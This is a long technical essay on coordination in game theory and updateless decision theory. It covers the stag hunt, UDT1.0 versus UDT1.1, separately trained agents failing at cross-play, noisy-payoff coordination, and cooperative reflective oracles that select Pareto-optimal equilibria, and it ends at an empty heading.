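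Cooperation depends much less on the players' similarity in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. A hunter who regards the other as a near-copy can treat their likeness as ordinary evidence of what the other will do. If that evidence makes the other at least 3/4 likely to hunt stag, he should hunt stag, even if he holds the other's choice fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, he would still gain 1 by defecting even if he were certain that his near-copy would cooperate.

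## Which coordination problems the shared-utility stag hunt isolates

Hunters who share a utility function have no reason to cheat each other, but they can still both end up hunting hare. In the comments on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Demski said that this version of the stag hunt points to "coordination problems which don't involve asymmetry / tie-breaking". He was separating one difficulty from others that arise among players with the same aims. Such players can face at least four difficulties, and a decision theory can handle some of them but not the rest.

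| What makes coordination hard | A small game |
|---|---|
| One equilibrium is better than another | Two players each press button 1 or button 2. If both press 1, each wins 100 dollars. If both press 2, each wins 200. A mismatch pays nothing. |
| Several plans are equally good | The same, except that either match pays 100. |
| The players observe different things | An experimenter tells each player privately which button to press. If both obey, each wins 500. If only one obeys, each wins 100. Otherwise they win nothing. |
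| The players have noisy evidence about which plan is best | If both press 1, each wins 100. If both press 2, each wins an amount that they can only estimate, and their estimates differ. |

Both players always win the same amount, so they share a utility function if they care only about the money. Slepnev made up the 100-or-200 game and the instruction game while arguing with Demski about UDT1.1.

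The shared-utility stag hunt belongs in the top row. Its best plan is unique, everyone knows what it is, and nobody has private information. The hunters can go wrong only if each expects the other to hunt hare. The 100-or-200 game, which resembles the examples used in theories of team reasoning, is slightly easier because a player should press 2 if the other is at least 1/3 likely to press it, while the threshold in the stag hunt with averaged payoffs was 3/8.

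Both thresholds are below one half, as they must be in a two-action game of this kind. Garrido-Merchán overlooks this in an example where two agents get $K$ if both choose 1, nothing if both choose 0, and $-P$ if they differ. The monograph describes a conflict between risk dominance and payoff dominance, but an agent should choose 1 if the other is at least $P/(K+2P)$ likely to do so. This threshold is always below one half, so the better equilibrium is also risk-dominant.

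A real conflict can appear once there are more actions. Suppose there are three buttons, and each player wins 300 if both press 3. If both press 1 or 2, in any combination, each wins 200. If only one presses 3, neither wins anything. Against a partner who presses buttons at random, 3 is worth 100 on average and the other two are worth about 133. Two learning agents that start out pressing at random would therefore find the best button the least rewarding, and might give it up before ever pressing it together. Garrido-Merchán lists several remedies, such as starting with optimistic estimates or forgiving a partner's early mistakes, and sensibly classifies them as ways of selecting an equilibrium rather than better ways of learning.

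### What UDT1.1 adds

Slepnev and Demski agreed that UDT1.1 corrects a fault in UDT1.0, but they disagreed about what the fault was. Slepnev thought that UDT1.0 handles observations badly and that UDT1.1 fixes this, which makes more equilibria reachable. He denied that the fix has anything to do with choosing between equilibria, and he used the two button games to distinguish the two problems.

The 100-or-200 game has two pure equilibria, and UDT1.0 can solve it. When Alice and Bob run the same algorithm on the same input, the algorithm can prove that it gets 200 if all its instances receiving this input press 2 and 100 if they all press 1, so it presses 2.

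The instruction game has only one equilibrium. Obeying is better whatever the other player does, because it raises the prize from 100 to 500 if the other obeys and from 0 to 100 if not. But suppose Alice's instruction is to press 1 and Bob's is to press 2. A proof-based UDT1.0 agent in Alice's position asks what follows if every instance told to press 1 does so. The prize is then 500 if Bob obeys and 100 if he doesn't. The agent hasn't worked out how its algorithm responds to Bob's instruction, so it can't prove a single figure for the prize. A UDT1.1 agent considers the mapping "obey whichever instruction arrives", proves that it yields 500, and follows it.

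Demski didn't see the problem. He thought a UDT1.0 agent should obey unless it believed that obeying made its other instance less likely to obey. The payoffs support him more strongly than he claimed. Let $a$ be the probability that the other player obeys if this one does, and $b$ the probability that the other obeys if this one doesn't. Then

$$EU(\text{obey}) = 500a + 100(1-a) = 100 + 400a, \qquad EU(\text{disobey}) = 100b.$$

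Since $b$ cannot exceed 1, disobeying is never better than obeying. They are equally good only if $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, when the agent is certain that the other will do the opposite. An agent that reasons with probabilities therefore doesn't need UDT1.1 here. Even a proof-based agent could nearly do without it by looking for bounds, since obeying guarantees at least 100 and disobeying can't yield more than 100. Slepnev's example is a problem only for an agent that insists on proving an exact value for each action.

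Demski thought that the best global policy is one Nash equilibrium among several, so an agent that chooses it is selecting an equilibrium. He also suspected that the 100-or-200 game does need UDT1.1. A UDT1.0 agent solves the game by assuming that the players' choices are correlated, but UDT1.0 has no mechanism that reliably makes the agent believe this. If the agent treats the other player's choice as independent and thinks the other player is less than 1/3 likely to press button 2, it presses button 1.

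But Slepnev was right that UDT1.1 doesn't remove this risk. When there is only one possible input, as in the plain stag hunt, the two versions compare the same options. Either can press 1 if the agent's mathematical intuition, $M$, assigns a low probability to the other player acting the same way.

But two rooms are rarely identical. Suppose that Alice finds her name on the door and Bob finds his. The payoffs are the same, but the players now have different inputs. UDT1.0 can no longer use the proof it relied on, because Alice's winnings depend on the response to seeing "Bob". A UDT1.1 agent compares four mappings and picks "press 2 under either name". This extra step of comparing mappings now determines whether the players can count on the better equilibrium. The earlier coin-toss example, from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, is the same game with smaller prizes.

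For his strongest example, Slepnev changed Dai's problem, in which two copies must give different answers, so that both prefer one of the winning pairs. Suppose they get 20 if the copy that receives 1 answers A and the copy that receives 2 answers B, 10 if they answer the other way round, and nothing if their answers match. This removes the tie, but a UDT1.0 agent still can't prove that answering A leads to any particular utility. If we swap the names of the second copy's answers, we get the 100-or-200 game with every prize divided by ten.

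Slepnev called one version of this game solvable by UDT1.0 and another unsolvable, and the only difference that matters is whether the two instances receive the same input. That supports his account of the fault. Demski's account also holds, because both versions have two unequal equilibria, and once the inputs differ, an agent that ranks whole mappings is ranking equilibria. Slepnev considered choosing whole mappings so important that he called it mystifying that two later theories, Armstrong's anthropic decision theory and Yudkowsky's functional decision theory, had gone back to choosing single actions.

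### Proof or judgement

Slepnev eventually traced the disagreement to his own habit of thinking in proofs and Demski's of thinking in probabilities. He preferred proofs because they let him distinguish what the theories do from what people hope they do. He acknowledged that a UDT1.0 agent with a good enough mathematical intuition might solve problems that a proof-based agent can't, but said the only way to find out was to formalise that intuition.

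Without such a formalisation, UDT1.0 is too easy to rescue. For almost any problem, someone who already knows the right answer can write down an $M$ that leads to it. That explains nothing, since another $M$ would lead to the worst answer.

A fairer test requires $M$ to be accurate. In Dai's original problem, where either pair of different answers is worth 10, suppose that $M$ assigns probability 1 to a single result for each possible answer. Suppose also that it is correct about the result of the answer the copy actually gives, and about what would happen if only that copy's answer changed. Any such $M$ leads the copies to different answers, so they win. If both copies answered A and won nothing, the first copy's $M$ would have to assign a payoff of 0 to A and, because the second copy answers A, a payoff of 10 to B. The first copy would then answer B, which contradicts the assumption. Both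 answering B is impossible for the same reason.

These requirements amount to the definition of a Nash equilibrium, since each copy correctly predicts that changing its own answer wouldn't help. That is enough in Dai's problem because both pure equilibria are equally good. In Slepnev's variant, UDT1.0 agents that predict accurately may still reach an equilibrium worth half as much as the other. In that equilibrium, the first copy answers B and the second answers A, and they get 10. The first copy correctly predicts 10 for B and nothing for A.

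The requirement of certainty is also hard to justify. In Dai's problem, two assignments pass the test, and nothing in the problem determines which is correct. An intuition that reflected this would be uncertain, so the agent would again have to compare probabilities with a threshold.

### Ties between equal plans

A tie does no harm to an agent acting alone, because the options tied for best are equally good. This is why Slepnev could treat tie-breaking as a technicality. Players who choose separately can each pick a best plan and still do badly if they pick different ones.

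Dai's two copies avoid this if both check the possible mappings in the same order and choose the first winning one. But suppose different programmers wrote the two agents, and one program lists "A on 1, B on 2" first while the other lists "B on 1, A on 2" first. If the first program receives 1 and the second receives 2, both answer A. They win nothing, and will win nothing every time they meet in these roles, whereas two agents tossing coins would win half the time. Both programs follow UDT1.1 correctly, but Dai called the fix straightforward only when all the agents have the same source code and preferences.

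Copies have the opposite problem when they must act differently but nothing distinguishes them, because any rule that sends one to A also sends the other there. Communication alone doesn't help, because each copy can already predict that it will receive the same message it sends. They can instead use independent coin tosses. Each copy tosses ten coins, reads the result as a binary number and sends it to the other, and the one with the lower number takes A. The numbers are equal in 1 of 1,024 cases. If each copy then tosses one more coin to choose its answer, the overall failure rate is 1 in 2,048.

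A tie between the best joint plans can make them not worth pursuing. Suppose two strangers each press one of three buttons. A match on either of the first two pays 100, a match on the third pays 80, and a mismatch pays nothing. If the strangers have no way to tell the first two apart and each picks one of them at random, they match half the time and expect 50. They would do better to press the third button and get 80. An agent that chooses the joint plan with the highest payoff will still aim for 100, which assumes that its partner breaks ties in the same way.

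If the buttons had numbers, many people would press 1 because it comes first. Game theorists call such an option salient. In *Salience reasoning in coordination games* (2021), Julius Schönherr discusses the common view that salience can help only if players also predict what others believe about each other's choices. He argues that this reasoning undermines itself, because these higher-order predictions defeat the predictions based on salience. If he is right, the players' success at pressing 1 needs another explanation, perhaps a shared habit.

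### Agents trained separately

Cooperative AI systems run into the same difficulty. Garrido-Merchán describes two agents that each send 0 or 1, scoring 1 if their symbols match and nothing otherwise. One training run produces a pair that always sends 0, and an independent run produces a pair that always sends 1. Neither run went wrong, and each pair gets a perfect score, but an agent from one run scores nothing with an agent from the other.

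Researchers call this test cross-play. It detects something that the agents' scores with their own training partners cannot. If a fraction $c$ of runs settle on 0 and the rest on 1, every run reports a score of 1, while two agents from randomly chosen runs score

$$c^2 + (1-c)^2$$

on average, which is only 1/2 if the conventions are equally common. Failure to choose the better of two unequal equilibria is easier to notice. In the 100-or-200 game, a pair that learned to press 1 would score 100, and anyone who knew the rules could see that it had missed 200.

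The monograph recommends cross-play for systems such as a fleet of warehouse robots that has to work over an unreliable network. As long as a central scheduler sees everything and issues all the instructions, the fleet is in effect a single agent, so its robots can't follow conflicting conventions. Once each robot has to act on its own sensors, the robots need shared conventions. Garrido-Merchán cites a method that Hu and colleagues developed in 2020 to keep agents from settling on arbitrary conventions in training.

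People have conventions of this kind too. In *Mindshaping, Coordination, and Intuitive Alignment*, Pérez-Zapata and Apperly summarise experiments in which different groups of people solved pure coordination games differently, but could adapt to coordinate with members of another group. Adapting takes some knowledge of who the partner is, which two agents fixed by separate training runs don't have. The participants' ability to adapt also suggests that the agents' failure in cross-play comes from how they were prepared and could be reduced by training them with varied partners.

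### Noisy evidence about the best plan

Players face a further problem when they have separate evidence about which plan is best and can't compare it. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two rescuers know that a victim is equally likely to be behind a left or a right door. Each gets a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8, then enters a door. They score 10 if both find the victim, −10 if both enter the empty room, and some penalty $p$ if they split up.

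If both follow their signals, both are right with probability 0.64, both are wrong with probability 0.04, and they split up with probability 0.32. Their expected score is

$$0.64(10) + 0.04(-10) + 0.32p = 6 + 0.32p.$$

If both rescuers follow their signals, they average 5.36 with a penalty of −2, not far below the 6 that a planner who saw both signals could achieve. With a penalty of −20, they average −0.4, so they do better to ignore their signals and always enter the same door, which averages 0. The switch happens at a penalty of −18.75. With harsher penalties, good evidence is useless to them, and they instead face a tie between the left and right doors, which are equally good as long as both rescuers choose the same one.

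UDT1.1 can handle the rescuers' problem because the probabilities are known, so an agent can compare the four mappings from signals to doors and choose the best. Noisy evidence becomes a separate difficulty when the players want a guarantee that doesn't depend on a prior. Jessica Taylor's *Buridan's ass in coordination games* gives the clearest example.

Two players each choose X or Y. They get 1 if both choose X, $u$ if both choose Y, and 0 if they differ, where $u$ is between 0 and 2. They can make a plan together before the game, but neither sees $u$. Each gets an independent estimate, drawn uniformly between $u - \varepsilon$ and $u + \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$. The natural plan is to choose Y if the estimate is above 1 and X otherwise. This works well unless $u$ is very close to 1. At $u = 1$, each estimate is equally likely to be above or below 1, so the players differ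 half the time and expect 0.5, although they would have gotten 1 by both choosing X or both choosing Y.

Taylor proved that no plan avoids this if the players randomise independently or not at all. For every such plan, there is a value of $u$ at which they fall at least 0.5 short of the best they could get. Let $q(u)$ be the overall probability that the first player chooses Y when the true value is $u$. A small change in $u$ changes the distribution of estimates only slightly, so $q$ is continuous. The proof then has three cases.

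- If $q(0)$ is at least 1/2, consider $u = 0$. The players get at most 1 when the first player chooses X and nothing when that player chooses Y, so they expect at most 0.5 when 1 was available.
- If $q(2)$ is at most 1/2, consider $u = 2$. They expect at most 1.5 when 2 was available.
- Otherwise $q$ starts below 1/2 and ends above it, so at some value of $u$ it equals 1/2. There the players match exactly half the time, whatever the second player does, and lose at least half of the larger of 1 and $u$.

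The size of $\varepsilon$ makes no difference to this. More accurate estimates only narrow the range of values at which the players do badly.

A shared random number solves the problem. In a slightly simplified version of Taylor's solution, both players see a threshold $T$ drawn uniformly from an interval of width $w$ that starts at $1 + \varepsilon$, and each chooses Y if their own estimate is above $T$. They differ only if $T$ falls between their two estimates, which are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so the probability of a mismatch is at most $2\varepsilon/w$. They also give up a little by choosing X for some values of $u$ just above 1. The total loss is never more than

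$$w + 2\varepsilon + \frac{2\varepsilon}{w}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0002 and $w$ is 0.02, this is about 0.04 for every value of $u$, compared with 0.5 for any plan without shared randomness. Taylor extended the method to any shared-utility game with finitely many actions in which the players see slightly different versions of the payoffs.

Several commenters doubted that randomness was the important part. One asked why the players couldn't agree on a fixed threshold beforehand. They could, but any fixed threshold fails for some value of $u$, and the guarantee is meant to hold for every $u$. Another concluded that the shared number helps only against an adversary who chooses $u$ without seeing it. Taylor accepted part of this, and had already noted in the post that two players with a common prior over $u$ need no randomness. If $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the natural plan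 loses only about $\varepsilon/3$ on average. The guarantee is useful when a prior is hard to specify or likely to be wrong. Programmers randomise sorting algorithms for the same reason, since an ordering that slows down a fixed method may occur in practice even without an adversary.

The proof uses only the continuity of $q$, so the same problem arises even without noise if the players' behaviour varies smoothly with $u$. Taylor expected this to hinder attempts to reach the best joint plan through individual improvements, because the smooth path from "both choose X" to "both choose Y" passes through policies worse than either.

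In *Inertial Coordination Games*, Koh, Li and Uzui (2024) analyse players who keep learning privately about a lasting fact while their earlier choices also affect the payoffs. In the long run, the players take the risk-dominant action if and only if they learn slowly, meaning that the precision of their beliefs grows more slowly than the square of the time elapsed. If they learn faster, their initial choices influence where they end up. If this result carries over to two-action games with shared utility, slow learners would end up at the better equilibrium, because in those games it is the risk-dominant one.

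### When choosing one action at a time is enough

Comparing whole policies, as UDT1.1 does, soon becomes impractical as the number of possible observations grows. UDT1.01, a 2024 proposal for an updateless agent that might one day run on a computer, returns to choosing one action at a time. Part of the work behind it concerns when this is good enough.

Choosing one action at a time is good enough if the agent's expected utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each situation, because each term can then be maximised alone. The prisoner's dilemma with averaged payoffs has this form, since each act of cooperation adds 1 whatever the other player does. The instruction game doesn't quite have this form. If the experimenter picks both instructions by tossing coins, obeying "press 1" adds 175 dollars on average if the agent would disobey "press 2" and 325 if it would obey. Both effects are positive,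 so choosing one action at a time still works. In the 100-or-200 game with names on the doors, pressing 2 in Alice's room adds 200 if Bob presses 2 and subtracts 100 if he presses 1. The sign of the effect depends on the response in Bob's room, so the agent has to consider both responses together.

The 2024 work also looks at a weaker condition, that the chance of each observation is a linear function of the agent's action probabilities. This makes an environment much easier to describe. Suppose an agent makes five decisions in a row, with two options each time, and sees one of two things after each decision. An unrestricted environment that reacts to the agent's whole policy then takes about 67 billion numbers to specify, and a linear one takes 992. Unfortunately, the expected utility need not be linear even if the chances are. In one example, an agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster,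 which is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with the same probability $p$ that the agent fights, so the agent expects

$$0.5(1-p) + p(1-p) = 0.5 + 0.5p - p^2.$$

The best policy is to fight with probability 1/4, for an expected utility of 9/16. An agent that took the monster's preparations as given would fight whenever $p$ was below 1/2. It would move towards $p = 1/2$ and get an expected utility of 0.5, the same as always playing safe.

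UDT1.01 handles this by improving its policy in small steps. The agent predicts its own policy, works out which action would raise its expected utility if that action became slightly more likely, and takes it. It fights if it predicts that it will fight less than a quarter of the time, and plays safe if it predicts more. As long as its predictions are accurate, the predicted probability of fighting should settle near 1/4.

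This method can settle on a policy that no small change improves but that is far from the best. If two copies in identical rooms play the 100-or-200 game and each presses 2 with probability $p$, their expected prize is $200p^2 + 100(1-p)^2$, which rises with $p$ only if $p$ is above 1/3. Copies that expected to press 2 less often than that would press 1 and win 100. An agent using the original theory, UDT1.0, would compare 200 with 100 directly and win 200. In the stag hunt with averaged payoffs, the local method leads the copies to hunt hare if their initial probability of hunting stag is below 3/8, the same threshold as for two hunters who treat each other's choices as independent.

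The proposal relies on the hope that local methods seldom get stuck when a policy covers many situations, because some small change will usually help. This may be true of many problems, but not of a stag hunt with more players. If a thousand instances of an agent must all hunt stag to succeed and all currently hunt hare, a small shift towards stag in any of their situations, or in all of them at once, makes things worse.

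## Cooperative oracles as a formal method of choosing the better equilibrium

Small improvements can leave players stuck hunting hare, but comparing all the equilibria at once would avoid this. In the comments on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Demski suggested cooperative oracles as a formal version of Slepnev's idea for players with different utilities. In his proposal, each player maximises its own expected utility and gets the probabilities of the others' actions from an oracle. Such players always reach a Nash equilibrium, and a cooperative oracle leads them to one that is at least close to Pareto-optimal among the equilibria. Demski thought this would let players choose a good equilibrium, an ability he credited to UDT1.1, even if they didn't share a utility function.

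Garrabrant developed cooperative oracles with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, and introduced them in *Cooperative Oracles* (2017). The idea builds on an earlier device, the reflective oracle.

### Programs that predict each other

If two programs play a game and each tries to predict the other by running the other's code, each simulation starts another simulation, and neither program ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) solved this problem with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can always answer. The best-known kind, a halting oracle, determines whether an ordinary program will ever stop, but it doesn't help here because it can't, in general, predict programs that consult a halting oracle themselves.

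A reflective oracle takes a program that outputs 0 or 1 and a probability $p$, and answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The program may itself consult the oracle.

- If the probability is above $p$, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is below $p$, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

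The last rule prevents paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more than 50% likely to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either answer would be wrong if the oracle always gave it, because always answering yes would make the program always output 0, and always answering no would make it always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program has exactly a 50% chance of outputting 1, and the rule allows a random answer in that case. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle satisfies these rules for all programs that are certain to finish.

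A hunter can use a reflective oracle by asking whether the other hunter is more than 3/4 likely to hunt stag, and hunting stag if the answer is yes. Fallenstein and colleagues gave a more general method for choosing between two actions. The player scales all utilities to lie between 0 and 1, then writes a program that simulates the rest of the game and outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + u(\text{first action}) - u(\text{second action})\big).$$

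The first action is better on average exactly when this program is more than 50% likely to output 1, so one question to the oracle is enough to tell which action is better. In the stag hunt, with payoffs divided by 4, the program outputs 1 with probability 5/8 if the other hunter hunts stag and 1/8 if not. If the other hunts stag with probability $q$, the overall probability is $1/8 + q/2$, which is above one half when $q$ is above 3/4, as before.

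When all the players choose in this way, the oracle's answers satisfy the rules if and only if the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium. For every Nash equilibrium, there is also a reflective oracle that makes the players follow it. An oracle can predict accurately while leading both hunters to the stag, leading both to the hare, or answering yes to each hunter with probability 3/4 so that they randomise.

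Demski used this result to defend the importance of Nash equilibria, arguing that they follow from maximising expected utility when agents can reason about each other the same way they reason about everything else. But the result doesn't favour one equilibrium over another, so the choice of oracle determines whether the hunters get 4 or 3.

### Choosing among consistent predictions

A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that also chooses well between equilibria. The bargaining post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series describes the method for a single game.

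1. Each player supplies a response rule, which specifies which of their own strategies they would accept, given everyone's strategies. A strategy here is a probability for each action.
2. A combination of strategies is consistent if every player accepts their own part in it.
3. The oracle picks a consistent combination that is Pareto-optimal among the consistent ones. If there are several, it picks one arbitrarily.

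Consistent combinations always exist if the response rules satisfy the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. A player must accept at least one strategy in every situation. A player who accepts two strategies in the same situation must also accept every mixture of them. If a sequence of situations and accepted strategies approaches a limit, the player must accept the limiting strategy in the limiting situation.

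Best responses meet these conditions. Row's best response is to hunt stag with probability 0 if Column's probability of hunting stag is below 3/4, and with probability 1 if it is above 3/4. At exactly 3/4, any probability is a best response for Row. On a graph, this rule is an unbroken line with a vertical step at 3/4. Column's rule gives a similar line, and the consistent combinations are the points where the two lines meet.

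A Pareto-optimal choice also exists. The consistent combinations form a closed and bounded set, so at least one of them maximizes the first player's utility. Among those, we can choose the best for the second player, then the third, and so on. No consistent alternative to the result makes one player better off without making another worse off. The order serves only to prove existence, since an oracle that used it would give the first player an advantage.

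The table shows the consistent combinations for the games used so far.

| Game and response rule | Consistent combinations | Payoffs to Row and Column | What the oracle picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, best response | Both hunt stag with probability 0, 3/4 or 1 | 3, 3; 3, 3; 4, 4 | Both hunt stag |
| Prisoner's dilemma, best response | Both defect | 1, 1 | Both defect |
| Prisoner's dilemma, matching | Both cooperate with the same probability $p$ | $1+2p$ each | Both cooperate |
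| Schelling Pub Game, best response | Both at the Xavier, both at the Yggdrasil, or both randomise | 20, 10; 10, 20; about 7.3 each | Either pub, with both players there |
| Chicken, best response | One swerves and the other dares, or each swerves with probability 1/2 | 4, 1 or 1, 4; 2, 2 | Any of the three |

In the stag hunt, the only Pareto-optimal equilibrium is for everyone to hunt stag, so the oracle must select it. Apart from ties, the oracle also has only one acceptable choice in any game where all the players together meet Slepnev's enforcement condition. Some equilibrium in such a game gives everyone their highest possible payoff, so an equilibrium that gives anyone less can't be Pareto-optimal. In a shared-utility game, the oracle therefore selects a best joint plan. If several plans tie for best, the players still follow the same one because they all consult the same oracle.

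The oracle goes further than Slepnev's rule in the Schelling Pub Game, where Alice and Bob prefer different pubs. It ensures that they meet, but its choice of pub is arbitrary. In chicken, the oracle can pick the equilibrium in which each driver swerves with probability 1/2, so they crash a quarter of the time. Each driver expects 2, and neither of the other equilibria is better for both, because each gives one driver only 1. Both would prefer to swerve for certain and get 3 each, but that isn't an equilibrium, since the best response to a driver who swerves is to dare.

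### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

The oracle can't change how players respond to its predictions. If Row cooperates with probability $p$ and Column with probability $q$, Row's expected payoff is $1 + 3q - p$, which falls as $p$ rises, whatever the value of $q$. Best-responding players therefore still defect, and mutual defection is the only consistent combination.

Cooperation requires a different response rule. Suppose each player matches the other's probability of cooperating. Any $p = q$ is then consistent, from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and each player's expected payoff is $1 + 2p$. An ordinary reflective oracle could select any of these, but a cooperative oracle must select $p = 1$.

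In the bargaining post, matching is one example of a broader idea. Each player has a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited, and the oracle picks a Pareto-optimal outcome in everyone's fair set. A player may still think it fair to exploit others. For example, Row might accept any outcome in which Row cooperates no more often than Column. If Column has the same attitude, the two fair sets overlap only where both cooperate equally often, and the oracle picks full cooperation.

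Fair sets are a formal version of Yudkowsky's procedure for bargainers who disagree about fairness. In an example from the post, adapted to the payoffs used here, each player thinks they should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. That would give the player 3.1 and the other 2.7. For every unit by which a player falls short of 3.1, they insist that the other fall short of 2.7 by at least 0.1. Working through the inequalities, we get

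$$p \le \frac{1.49 + 1.3q}{3.1} \quad\text{and}\quad q \le \frac{1.49 + 1.3p}{3.1}.$$

The best outcome that satisfies both is for each to cooperate with probability about 0.83, which is worth about 2.66 to each. Each player loses about a third of a unit because their demands are incompatible, but still does much better than the 1 they would get by defecting.

Matching has weaknesses as a general rule. If a matching player meets someone who always cooperates 1 percentage point less often than their opponent, the only consistent outcome is mutual defection, since any positive probability would have to be lower than itself. A matching player also cooperates fully with an unconditional cooperator, and so gets 3 when defecting would yield 4. The more relaxed rule, under which Row cooperates no more often than Column, allows Row to exploit an unconditional cooperator but doesn't guarantee it.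 If Row cooperates with probability $p$ against such a player, Row gets $4 - p$ and Column gets $3p$. Every value of $p$ is Pareto-optimal, so Column's payoff can be anywhere from 0 to 3, depending on the oracle's arbitrary choice.

According to a comment under the bargaining post, the researchers were originally looking for an agent that cooperates with its copies under any reflective oracle but is never exploited, even slightly. The cooperative oracle approach relaxes the first requirement by choosing the oracle as well as the agent.

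### The jailer and other bystanders

So far, we have treated each game on its own, but an oracle has to answer questions about all programs at once. This makes ordinary Pareto optimality useless. Suppose a jailer watches the prisoner's dilemma. He can't affect the game, but his utility is the negative of the prisoners' total. Anything that helps both prisoners hurts him, so every outcome is Pareto-optimal, including mutual defection. Leaving out this one jailer wouldn't solve the problem because, as Garrabrant pointed out, for every program with a utility function, there is another with the opposite one.

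The next post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series deals with this by tracking who depends on whom. Player $i$ depends on player $j$ if $j$'s actions can affect $i$'s utility or what $i$ considers fair. Dependence is transitive, so anyone who depends on $i$ also depends on $j$. A change is a stratified Pareto improvement for player $i$ if it meets three conditions.

1. Player $i$ is better off.
2. Nobody on whom player $i$ depends is worse off.
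3. Players who don't depend on player $i$ act as before.

An outcome is stratified Pareto-optimal if no consistent alternative is an improvement of this kind for anyone.

The prisoners depend on each other but not on the jailer. A move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation therefore counts as an improvement for either prisoner, however much the jailer dislikes it. A move back doesn't count as an improvement for the jailer, because he depends on the prisoners and they would be worse off. The third condition also stops an improvement in one game from changing an unrelated one, since the oracle shouldn't get two hunters to hunt the stag by changing how two strangers play chicken.

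If there are finitely many players, a stratified optimum always exists. We can construct one by starting with a group whose members depend only on each other, choosing a Pareto-optimal outcome for them and fixing their strategies. We then do the same for the next group, treating the first group's behaviour as given. In the example, the prisoners settle on cooperation first, and the jailer has to accept it.

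With infinitely many players, there may be no first group. Suppose there is a player for every integer. Each player chooses a number between 0 and 1 and wants it to be as high as possible, but insists on choosing exactly half the previous player's number unless that number is 0, when any choice is acceptable. In a consistent outcome, either everyone chooses 0 or some player is the first to choose a positive number and the numbers halve from there. Every such outcome has a stratified improvement. If player 0 is the first with a positive number, player −1 could choose 1 instead of 0, with player 0 choosing 1/2, player 1 choosing 1/4 and so on. Player −1 is better off, and nobody on whom player −1 depends is affected. The same argument then applies to player −2, player −3 and so on without end.

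The post therefore introduces a weaker standard. An outcome is almost stratified Pareto-optimal if, for each player, it is a limit of outcomes that are stratified Pareto-optimal for that player. In the chain, the outcome in which everyone chooses 0 qualifies. If the first positive number is 1 and belongs to a player very far back, player 0 has a tiny number but can't raise it without violating the halving rule. As the first player with a positive number moves further back, each player's number approaches 0.

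This result is disappointing for the players, since any of them could have had more. The post defends the weaker standard because oracles give players only continuous access to each other's behaviour, so an improvement should count only if it persists under arbitrarily small changes. An ordinary stag hunt doesn't need the weaker standard, because it has two players who depend only on each other.

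The definition of dependence is a bigger problem. One commenter supposed that the third player could give an extra $10^{-10}$ units of utility to one prisoner or the other. The prisoners then depend on the third player, so he counts fully in deciding what is Pareto-optimal, and mutual defection becomes acceptable again. The post's author agreed that the definition was too binary but had no solution to offer.

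Slepnev's enforcement condition avoids the original jailer problem in the stag hunt, because two hunters can guarantee themselves 4 each whatever a spectator wants. But the commenter's third player defeats this condition too. He can grant a negligible bonus, which raises each hunter's highest payoff to slightly more than 4, and the hunters can't both get that payoff. This puts an easy stag hunt outside Slepnev's boundary.

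Commenters suggested two ways around the difficulty. One, under another copy of the post, was to measure dependence by how much one player's choice can change another's utility. In the prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner's choice can change the other prisoner's payoff by 3, while the third player can change it by only $10^{-10}$. The measure seems sensible, but we would still need a rule for how much influence a player should have on the outcome, given their power.

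The second suggestion was to reject any outcome if some group could make all its members better off, whatever everyone else did. This works well in the stag hunt, because two hunters who are getting 3 can guarantee themselves about 4. But in some games the rule rejects every outcome. If three people divide a cake by majority vote, for example, there are always two who can gain by voting to split the third person's share.

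### The existence theorems

The proofs in Garrabrant's series concern players' strategies within a given game. Turning a set of strategies into an oracle that answers questions about every program takes more work, which a September 2018 write-up claims to do. Its first theorem states that some reflective oracle is almost stratified Pareto-optimal for all players, and fully stratified Pareto-optimal for finite groups whose members depend only on each other or on other such groups. The second theorem concerns finite games in which all the players are certain to choose an action and have continuous response rules. For every consistent combination of strategies in such a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. If the combination is also Pareto-optimal among the consistent ones, some cooperative oracle does the same. The write-up sketches an argument for part of the first theorem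 but omits the full proofs because of their length.

The continuity condition excludes exact best response, the rule that made the stag hunt work above. A best-responding hunter jumps from hare to stag when the other's probability of hunting stag passes 3/4. A continuous rule must change gradually, but the change can be as steep as we like. Suppose a hunter always hunts hare below 0.74, always hunts stag above 0.76 and changes steadily in between. Two such hunters have consistent points at 0, about 0.755 and 1, nearly the same as under exact best response. For exact best responders, the result of Fallenstein and colleagues already guarantees a reflective oracle that leads both hunters to the stag.

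*Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* explains why the condition is hard to remove. Kakutani's theorem lets a player accept a set of strategies, but a program has to do something definite. The natural interpretation of this set is everything the program might do under different oracles, since oracles can answer borderline questions with different odds. The problem is that this set may not include every mixture of its members.

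In the post's counterexample, player A tosses a fair coin. Player B asks the oracle whether A is more than 50% likely to output 1, which is a borderline question. If the oracle answers yes with probability $s$, B makes the first of three moves with probability $s^2$, the second with probability $s(1-s)$ and the third with probability $1-s$. With $s = 1/2$, these are 25%, 25% and 50%. With $s = 1$, B always makes the first move. An equal mixture of these two distributions would be 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%. To get 62.5% for the first move, $s$ must be about 0.79, but the other moves then have probabilities of about 17% and 21%. No oracle produces the mixture, so B's possible responses don't satisfy Kakutani's conditions.

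### A solution imposed from above

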